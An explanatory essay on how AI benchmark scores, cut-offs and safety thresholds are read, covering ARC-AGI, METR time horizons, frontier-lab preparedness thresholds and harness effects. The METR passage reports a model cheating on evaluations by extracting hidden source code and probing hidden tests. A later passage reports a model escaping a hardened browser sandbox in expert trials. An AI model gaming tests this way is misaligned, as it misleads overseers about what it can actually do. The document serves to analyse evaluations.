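A solved task is stronger evidence than a failed one. A model can fail because it lacks the ability, because the interface discards its notes, or because it runs out of moves. A run of successes shows that none of these problems makes the tasks impossible for that model.

How high a score must be to be informative depends on the test. For ARC-AGI-2, the 5% line is a reasonable guide. For ARC-AGI-3, the scoring rules give a more precise one. Each hidden game has at least six levels, so an AI that beats only first levels can score at most 1/21, or about 4.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, so it must have beaten some later levels. The foundation's check with a million random moves rules out blind luck as the source of that score. Opus 4.8's 1.5% was a record at the time, but it could have come entirely from about 17 tutorial levels.

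A score clearly above zero does not prove that a system has fluid intelligence, because programs that rely on search can also reach such scores. Icecuber's brute-force search scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1, more than GPT-4.5 scored five years later. According to ARC Prize Foundation, the winning entry in the 2025 preview competition for the games scored 12.58% with a small neural network that steered its search towards moves likely to change the picture.

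In a comment that Willison reproduced, Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows a system has something beyond memorised skill, but "says rather little about how intelligent your system is".

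## How cut-off scores and capability thresholds are read

A cut-off turns a continuous measure into a yes-or-no claim. If a prize requires 85%, a system that scores 86% qualifies and one that scores 84% does not, even though the two results are almost the same. In AI research, the usual cut-offs are the human level, the score that wins a prize, the length of task a model completes half the time, and the level of dangerous capability at which a developer must add safeguards.

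Chance can decide the result when a system's true success rate is close to the cut-off. Suppose a system must solve at least 85 of 100 tasks to pass. If its true success rate is 80%, it will still pass about 13% of the time, and over five attempts on fresh sets of tasks it has about an even chance of passing at least once. A system with a true rate of 90% will fail about 4% of the time.

Developers can also try several settings and report the best result. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call this "benchmaxxing". They were commenting on OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, in which five figures changed after publication. The model's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in an embargoed draft and 99.99% in the live post, so a cut-off of 99% would have fallen between them. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel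 AI gave a milder explanation, saying that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model's settings and the grading are still changing.

### Human parity

ARC Prize compares AI with people because it regards the human mind as the "only existence proof of general intelligence". But "human level" can refer to a panel, an average or a median. On ARC-AGI-2, the human panel scores 100% because the test only includes tasks that people had solved, while people succeeded on 66% of attempts, or 75% when grouped by task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.1%, which is above the 66% average, below the 75% average and far below the panel's 100%.

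For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize compares the number of moves a model makes with a human baseline. At its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed human parity by this measure.

ARC Prize's summary compares Astra with "the median tested human", but the baseline is the median among only the people who completed the level. On levels that many people failed, Astra therefore beat a higher standard than the phrase suggests. The result also depends on the Provider Adapter harness, since Astra scored only 62.7% overall with the Standard harness. The comparison counts only moves and does not measure how much calculation Astra needed between them.

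ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. A model's score therefore depends mostly on whether it works out the rules at all. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people, even in games it could solve.

TNW reported that OpenAI treated the 99.9% score as the start of the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Both positions are compatible with the same test results because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so matching humans on them covers only a small part of that ability.

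### The 85% prize line

When ARC Prize launched its competition in June 2024, it offered the Grand Prize for a score of 85% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It initially described 85% as the average human score on the public evaluation set. A day later, ARC Prize (2024) withdrew this claim because the published research had tested people only on the easier training tasks. In that research, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, a New York University team gave online workers 40 random training tasks in 2021. On average, about 84% of the workers solved each task.

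The organisers had considered a target as high as 95% to 100%, and ARC Prize called the final choice of 85% "somewhat arbitrary". It considered 85% high enough to count the benchmark as solved and low enough to allow for faults in the tasks. Later data show that this target does not match any human level. In the larger study by LeGris and colleagues, people's average success was below 85% on both public sets, but at least one person solved almost every task.

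Chollet and colleagues kept the 85% threshold for the 2025 competition, which used the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks. On the simplest item response curve, a system that scores 85% has an ability about 1.7 units above the difficulty of the tasks, so the same score requires more ability when the tasks are harder.

In 2024, entrants also had to publish their code, and their programs had to finish within 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access. ARC Prize argued that without a limit on computation, someone could pass by brute-force search, which would not show the efficient learning it was looking for. In December 2024, o3 scored 87.5%, above the cut-off, but did not win the prize because it did not meet all of these conditions.

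ARC Prize described beating ARC-AGI as necessary but not sufficient for AGI. It also said that businesses did not trust AI because models made things up and gave inconsistent answers, and predicted that a solution to ARC-AGI would "at a minimum" solve this problem. Commercial models have since scored far above 85%, but the problem remains. On a knowledge benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, according to TNW. ARC Prize may have meant that the solution would be an efficient program that generalizes from core knowledge, rather than a large commercial model, but in that case a high score alone would not show that a model is reliable.

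ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* requires a score of 100% for the Grand Prize in the 2026 competition on the games, which leaves no allowance for faulty tasks or a single lapse. Failing only the last level of one six-level game removes 6/21 of that game's score, which would reduce an otherwise perfect result over 55 games to 99.5%.

### The 50% time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, uses a cut-off of 50% success. Its suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times skilled people on the tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and has each model attempt every task several times. It then fits a curve relating each model's success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

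The curve is an item response curve with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−steepness × (ln(50% horizon) − ln(task length))))

In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) rearranged the formula to give the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × (1/p − 1)^(1/steepness)

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a steepness of about 0.58, from which the rest of the curve follows by arithmetic:

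| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 min | METR's estimate |
| 95% | about 2 min | extrapolation |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | extrapolation |

The same model can have a time horizon of nearly five hours at one success-rate cut-off and two minutes at another. The extrapolated figures are probably too low, because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve too shallow. METR tested this effect on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting all its attempts at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. But the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 because the new curve was steeper, even though the model's record had only improved.

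METR (2026) explained in a January post that it does not report a 99% horizon because doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

The 50% figure is also imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The suite has few long tasks, so a handful of tasks can change the estimate for a strong model. When METR removed the public tasks, the horizon for Opus 4.6 dropped from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model had done well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

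The hours in a five-hour horizon measure how long a task would take a person, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much sooner. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model may do much better or worse on a particular one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can't tell in advance which tasks belong to which group can't safely delegate them. METR adds that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

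Changing the cut-off can change the apparent speed of progress. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% with human reliability, since people also fail more often on longer tasks. It measures the longest task length at which a model is still more reliable than the human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Part of the difference may arise because, when the reliability curves for people and models are nearly parallel, a small improvement greatly shifts the point where they cross. This sensitivity also makes the faster trend less certain.

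In June 2026, METR could not settle on a single figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
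|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these values a robust measurement, and it considers values above 16 hours unreliable in any case. The standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a user who needs the work done properly. However, it may understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

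### Safety thresholds

METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached a capability threshold set by OpenAI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for capabilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Critical threshold for self-improvement is fully automated AI research. METR judged that the model had not reached it, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

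In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. No percentage score corresponds directly to either description. OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative" cut-offs, and may then ask experts to investigate further. An internal advisory group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

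OpenAI's assessment of Astra changed within a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that the model had Critical capabilities. Although its tests were unfinished, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold.

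Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the material had been in the model's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. These results are much closer to the threshold's wording than a benchmark score is, but OpenAI still had to judge whether they amounted to "many" critical systems.

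Anthropic also sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, describes CB-1 as the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use such weapons, with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold. CB-2 concerns new weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, its earlier wording referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, and Anthropic revised it to refer to a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. On a plain reading, though, replacing a leading specialist is harder than helping a team that already has experts, so a model might have met the earlier threshold without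 meeting the revised one.

Developers may treat a threshold as crossed on incomplete evidence because a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The model might have passed with a better prompt or better tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Passing an easy test does not prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but it removes one reason to believe the model lacks it. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help with biological weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards, according to the model's *System card*.

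The decision also depends on the cost of each kind of error. A miss leaves a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and a false alarm restricts a model that did not need it. If P is the probability that a model has crossed the line, safeguards are worth their cost when

P × cost of a miss > (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

If a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are justified whenever P is above 1%. OpenAI's framework relies on judgement instead of explicit figures like these, but its definition of severe harm implies that a miss could be very harmful.

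False alarms also cause problems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Some of those affected will be defenders trying to fix the same flaws that attackers want to exploit. Developers can limit the disruption by applying different safeguards to different users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

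Anthropic has also tried to make fewer decisions depend on disputed thresholds. It committed to writing risk reports to a stricter standard for every leading model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* says this avoids relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 instead uses a comparison, reasoning that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had already judged very low. This takes less work than a new assessment, but any mistake about Claude Fable 5 carries over to Claude Opus 5.

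Safeguards apply unless a model is shown to be below a safety threshold, whereas the label of AGI is withheld until a model is shown to merit it. OpenAI restricted work on Astra on the basis of "cannot rule out", and ARC Prize withheld the label of AGI because, in Knoop's words, "we lack evidence". Both responses are reasonable, because wrongly withholding safeguards could do a great deal of harm, while wrongly withholding the label does little.

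### Why saturation is not proof of an ability

A test is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates strong systems. A model that solves all 120 tasks may have a true success rate as low as about 97.5%, by the same calculation that applied to a score of zero. On the simplest curve, its ability could be 3.7 units above the difficulty of the tasks, or much more.

A perfect score is strong evidence of an ability only if systems without the ability would rarely get one. Suppose every system with the ability would get a perfect score. If 5% of systems without it would too, a perfect score makes the odds that a system has the ability 20 times higher. If half of them would, the odds only double.

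Publicity and prize money can raise that second percentage. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, Mitchell applies Goodhart's law to ARC: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. She worries that people aiming for the top score will find methods that reach it without the abstract reasoning the puzzles were meant to test. Her example is Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who had GPT-4o generate about 5,000 programs for each task, revised the most promising ones and chose answers by a vote among the programs' outputs. This solved about half of a sample of public evaluation tasks, but Mitchell doubts that it involved any abstraction. She recommends changing the private tasks continually.

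A test also covers only part of the ability it is named after. According to TNW, Astra made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 but scored no higher than its predecessor on the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in use at its launch. But Astra set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. How general the improvement appears depends on which other tests one includes.

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's result, that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. But if a harder test always replaces a saturated one, critics can fairly ask what result would ever count as proof. ARC Prize usually answers that a gap remains as long as some tasks are easy for people and hard for AI. Its plans fit that answer less well, because it is considering tests of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, and of open-ended innovation, and neither is easy for most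 people.

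## The same model with more computation or a different harness

Some experiments on ARC-AGI keep the model fixed and change only how much it computes or the software around it, so new training can't explain any difference in score. These changes have raised some scores from near zero to near 100%.

### o3-preview with 6 and 1,024 samples per task

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview version of o3 on the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. OpenAI chose two levels of test-time compute, 6 and 1,024 samples (separate attempts at an answer) per task.

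| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize reported a 172-fold increase in compute, or about 7.4 doublings. The score rose by 11.8 points, an average of about 1.6 points per doubling. On the simplest item response curve, that rise corresponds to about 0.8 units of ability.

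Dividing the tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings, so the extra compute went into more attempts, not longer ones. Returns from extra attempts tend to shrink. If one sample in 100 is right on some task, 6 samples will include a right answer about 6% of the time, and 1,024 samples almost always will. But the system still has to recognise the right answer among a thousand wrong ones, and a simple vote would fail if the wrong answers mostly agreed with each other. Chollet speculated that o3 did this by using a second model to evaluate its chains of reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, reasoning models' scores typically level off with more thinking time.

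ARC Prize's $26 estimate uses the later price of o3-pro and is far below the $200 in the forum post that compared o3 with Gemini 3 Pro. By ARC Prize's estimate, the price of a 75% score fell about 50-fold in 11 months, rather than the 400-fold implied by the $200 figure.

OpenAI had trained the preview model on 75% of the public training set. Both settings used the same trained model, so this training can't by itself explain the 11.8-point gap between their scores. But it may have raised both scores, and it may have made extra samples more useful. ARC Prize had not tested a version without the ARC training, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much the training contributed.

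The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. According to OpenAI, the released version was a different model, had less test-time compute available, could process images and had further training for chat. OpenAI also said it had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI, although ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure likely. Because the two versions differ in several ways, the drop from 75.7% to 53% doesn't measure the effect of any single change.

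The two settings of the released o3 use the same model. ARC Prize listed their costs only for ARC-AGI-2, where medium effort cost about twice as much per task as low effort. If the ratio was similar on ARC-AGI-1, doubling the cost raised the score there by 12 points, or about half a unit of ability. Each doubling for the preview model added about a tenth of a unit. Letting a model reason for longer may therefore help much more than drawing more samples, at least until the reasoning is long enough for most tasks.

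High effort gave no usable score, because o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but they were the easier tasks. Counting the missing answers as failures would give about 30%, lower than at either of the other settings. On tasks that o3 solved at both medium and high effort, it consistently used more tokens at high effort to reach the same answer.

Chollet concluded from the preview results that "architecture is everything" and that more compute could not have produced such scores with GPT-4. The experiment included only o3, so it didn't test this. Ryan Greenblatt's earlier work with GPT-4o is some evidence against the strong version of the claim. GPT-4o scored 5% when it answered directly, but it solved about half of a sample of the easier public tasks when Greenblatt had it write and revise thousands of programs for each task. His software ran the programs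 on the example grids, which reliably ruled out most wrong answers.

### Why more reasoning made Astra cheaper

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games at six levels of reasoning effort with each of two harnesses. The table gives each run's semi-private score and total cost.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
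| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points and cut the cost by 46%. ARC Prize published the figures without explaining the fall, but the way costs build up in a game suggests a reason:

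cost of a game = number of moves × (cost of text sent + cost of text written)

Before every move, the harness sends the model the history of the game, which OpenAI said in July 2026 could reach 175,000 characters. Most of it is grids, which OpenAI's models read at about one token per character. TNW reports that Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If the same limit applied to Astra, reading a full history cost up to $1.75 per move, as much as writing 35,000 tokens.

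Extra reasoning therefore adds fairly little to the price of each move, and it can save many moves. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 50 moves. An AI that understands the level and finishes in 25 moves makes 25 requests. One that never works it out makes 250 requests before the harness stops it at five times the baseline. The successful AI would have to spend ten times as much on each move to cost the same overall.

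The Standard harness also makes long games more expensive by deleting old messages. AI companies store the processed beginning of a prompt and charge much less for it if the next request begins with the same text. Deleting the oldest message changes the beginning, so much of the discount disappears. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) measured this with GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, on short artificial tasks. Deleting old turns reduced the number of tokens by 10% to 16%, but the bill was 2.9 to 4.0 times as high as with the full history. The share of input tokens that qualified for the discount fell from 94% to 48%.

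An AI that plays very poorly can also cost little to run, because the levels come in order and an AI stuck on level 2 never incurs the cost of levels 3 to 6. This may be why low effort, which had the worst score, cost less than medium effort.

Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, which is harder to explain. With private reasoning switched off, the model may have reasoned in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps, whereas at low effort it may have done a little private reasoning, which the harness discarded. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so chance may also have contributed.

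All six scores with the Provider Adapter lie between 96.7% and 99.9%, too close to 100% to show how reasoning effort affects accuracy. The drop from 99.9% at high effort to 98.6% at maximum effort is therefore not evidence that extra reasoning did harm. The cost fell with each increase in effort, and was 26% lower at maximum effort than with no reasoning. This is consistent with the idea that a model that understands a game better needs fewer moves.

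### What each harness keeps between moves

With the Standard harness, each move goes through four steps:

1. The harness sends the model a short prompt, the stored history and the current grid.
2. The model reasons in private and then writes a visible reply that ends with an action.
3. The harness carries out the action, adds the visible reply and the new grid to the history, and discards the private reasoning.
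4. If the history has grown beyond the limit, the harness deletes the oldest messages.

The prompt invites the model to leave itself notes in its visible replies, but the model loses anything it doesn't write there by the next move. A grid has 4,096 cells, so a history of 175,000 characters holds about 42 grids at most. An attempt at one level can last 250 moves, and by then the model can no longer see how the level began.

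The Provider Adapter changes the last two steps. It keeps the model's private reasoning and returns it with the next request, in a sealed form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction.

Suppose a model notices on move 12 that a block slides only while a switch is pressed, but replies with only its next action. With the Standard harness, on move 13 the model sees the earlier grids and actions and has to infer the rule again. With the Provider Adapter, it still has the reasoning in which it found the rule. By move 60, the Standard harness has deleted the grids from which the model could infer the rule, while the Provider Adapter may have kept the rule in a summary.

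The difference between the two harnesses was largest at the lower effort levels. For Astra, it was 36 points at maximum effort, 45 at high and about 80 at low. TNW pointed out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

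### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI had already run a similar experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that, on the 25 public games, the model scored 13.3% with the official harness of the time and 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and turned on compaction. The model's official score of 7.8% comes from the 55 semi-private games. Comparing that score with 38.3% would suggest an almost fivefold gain, but part of the difference comes from changing the games.

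For the same reason, the result doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol would have beaten Claude Opus 5. The Decoder compared OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. There is no reliable way to convert scores between the two sets. ARC Prize Foundation wrote at launch that the private games were much harder than the public ones, but in its later testing policy, it wrote that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores with the official harness fit the launch statement.

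OpenAI reported that the model also wrote about one-sixth as many output tokens with the new settings. Because it kept its earlier reasoning, it no longer had to interpret the game afresh at each move, so it thought less before acting and followed more coherent strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one public game with OpenAI's harness, though no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness. OpenAI estimated from published logs of human play that the average human tester scored 48%, so the model still scored below the average tester on the public games.

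OpenAI tested its own model, and it sells the two settings and recommends them to customers. ARC Prize later tested Astra independently and found a large effect of the same kind. But OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two settings, so its experiment doesn't show whether retained reasoning or compaction mattered more.

### Reasoning, summaries and notes

Lencevicius separated the parts of the harness for a different company's model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. He ran it on four games with ARC Prize's software and changed one component at a time. The Provider Adapter scored 63 points higher than the Standard harness, and the versions in between recovered different shares of that gap:

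| What the harness does with old turns | Invitation to take notes | Returns private reasoning | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them (Standard) | yes | no | 0% |
| Summarises them | no | no | 43% |
| Summarises them | yes | no | 86% |
| Summarises them (Provider Adapter) | no | yes | 100% |

Summaries and notes together closed most of the gap even though the model never saw its earlier reasoning. Notes and retained reasoning seem partly interchangeable, which makes sense if both mainly carry forward the same conclusions. Each version had only one run per game, so another run could change these shares considerably.

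Astra's results without reasoning support the same conclusion. With reasoning set to "none", the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. If that setting means that the model produced no private reasoning, the Provider Adapter had none to retain, so compaction or some other feature of the conversation format must have caused the rise.

In a more controlled experiment by Lencevicius, deleting old turns from a model's history hurt its accuracy only when it couldn't look up the lost information again. In the artificial task, the model learns a fact early on and later has to choose it from ten options. GPT-6 Luna was right in all 200 episodes with its full history available, and in all 200 when the harness deleted old turns but let it look the fact up again. When it couldn't look the fact up, it was right in 15, slightly below the 20 expected by chance. Claude Haiku 5.5 was also right in all 200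 when it could look the fact up, but in none when it couldn't, because it declined to choose.

Inviting GPT-6 Luna to take notes raised its success rate in the hardest condition only from 7.5% to 28.5%. The main obstacle was that the model usually did not write down the fact it would need later. Its notes contained that fact in just 21.5% of episodes, and it used the fact correctly in all of them.

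A player in an ARC-AGI-3 game can often relearn a forgotten rule by experimenting again, so forgetting is less permanent than in the artificial task. But relearning uses up moves, and the scoring formula squares the penalty for extra moves. A model that keeps relearning the same rule could therefore understand each situation well and still score close to zero.

### Harnesses built for the games

ARC Prize Foundation's main evidence against harnesses came from an experiment before launch. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from a team at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

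ARC Prize Foundation concluded that neither the format of the grids nor an inability to read them could explain the model's earlier zero, since the model scored 97.1% through the same interface. The foundation also concluded that success with a specially engineered harness does not carry over from seen to unseen games.

The evidence for the first conclusion is good. It shows directly that a model can score zero on a task it is able to do with different software. The second conclusion is less secure. The foundation says the researchers worked with three games, and TR87 is not one of them, so by that account the harness did carry over to at least one unseen game. The Decoder described TR87 as a known environment, which seems to conflict with the foundation's account unless the researchers had met the game in some other form. BP35 is also unusually hard, and only two of 14 people completed it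 in the foundation's trials. Failure on it may have more to do with its difficulty than with whether the researchers had seen it.

The Duke harness let the model write and run Python code to search the record of its own moves, but didn't supply solutions to particular games. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version from the same team, with a better comparison. The team gave models a coding agent (software that lets a model write files and run programs) and tested them with and without a complete, searchable log of the game. Adding the log raised scores on the 25 public games by an average of 18.0 points.

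Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% with the coding agent and the log. The log added between 15.7 and 21.0 points, depending on the model, so Opus 4.6 would have scored about 21% to 27% with the coding agent alone. At launch, its official score on the semi-private games was 0.50%, without code or a log. The two scores come from different games, so the gap between them doesn't measure the exact effect of the tools, but that effect was evidently large.

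Fox and colleagues developed their harness with access to the public games, which the foundation treats as a form of overfitting. Their results on NetHack, an old dungeon game unrelated to ARC, are some evidence against overfitting. The searchable log raised NetHack scores to as much as 2.2 times those of the coding agent alone. Their prompt is only about 30 lines long, and they found that further aids, such as tools for writing notes, added little. A log that a model can search with code looks like a general memory aid, even though the team first built it for ARC.

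ARC Prize later ran Astra with PRO-LONG too. Astra wrote separate programs for reading the board, predicting moves and planning, and in a maze game it added new ones for guards and patrols. ARC Prize counts such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its trials had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia, but the article doesn't specify which set of games Nvidia used.

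### The dispute over fair test conditions

At launch, the ARC Prize Foundation refused to use harnesses for official scores. Chollet argued that a generally intelligent system should need no special help, and the foundation added that the test should not measure the human intelligence that goes into designing a special-purpose system. To show how little a high public score could mean, it released a "harness" that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Scores from other harnesses went on a separate community leaderboard for self-reported results, which the foundation does not normally check.

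The foundation expected good ideas to move from harnesses into models. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which began as an outside method for getting GPT-3 to reason in steps and eventually led to o1. Whether a feature counts as outside help or as part of the model can therefore change over time.

OpenAI complained that the official test was not neutral. It trains its models to reason privately and keep that reasoning throughout a conversation, and its products run them the same way. The test discarded the reasoning after each move, which put the model in a situation it had not been trained for. OpenAI therefore holds that benchmark scores reflect both the model and less visible choices about software and prompts.

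In reply, Chollet ruled out harnesses made to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that developers had not made for ARC-AGI-3 and that all of a company's customers could use. He granted that this created "a potential parity issue", because companies offer different settings, but found it acceptable as long as they reported the settings and cost clearly. A related question was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked memory features already available for Claude. If so, part of the official gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 came from the interface.

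Chollet's rule depends more on where a tool came from than on what it does. It allows retained reasoning and compaction. It excludes Duke's searchable log because the team built it for these games, although the log also helps on NetHack. The rule would presumably allow the same kind of log if a company added it to its general product. One practical advantage of the rule is that a judge can usually find out why someone built a tool more easily than how general it is.

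ARC Prize now publishes both the Standard and the Provider Adapter scores and labels each one. By default, it gives models no additional tools, such as code execution or web search. It still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Its policy limits spending to $10,000 per run, although all twelve of Astra's published runs cost more.

ARC Prize's stated policy is to try to give people and AI systems the same test procedure. On that principle, OpenAI has the better argument about discarded reasoning, since no human player forgets every thought between moves. The Standard harness also gives models an advantage, because they can write notes and the people in the trials could not. But the experiments on notes showed that a model that can write anything down may still fail to record what it will need. The Standard score therefore depends partly on how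 well a model takes notes, which is a useful skill but a different one from working out the rules of a new game.

OpenAI also advises comparing models using its recommended settings, but this advice is less convincing. Other companies' models have different features, and testing each model with its company's best settings compares whole products.

### The part played by training

With the model fixed, a gain in score must come from the added computation or the harness, but the size of the gain can depend on the model's training. A model that has learned to rely on retained reasoning will lose a lot when a harness discards that reasoning, while one trained to keep careful notes might lose very little. Another model could therefore show a much larger or smaller difference between these two harnesses than the 36 points Astra showed at maximum effort.

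The harness also doesn't explain most of the improvement between models. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and Astra scored 62.7%, a difference of about 55 points. Even with retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored 96.7% on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning. The difference in games is very unlikely to explain so large a gap, so something about the model had changed.

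The change could come from a broader ability to learn unfamiliar rules or from training on many similar games. The foundation regards the second as overfitting, but a model trained that way would also need fewer moves, less reasoning and less money. It could even gain from a better harness, as Astra did, because it would still have to keep track of which practised rules applied to the current game.

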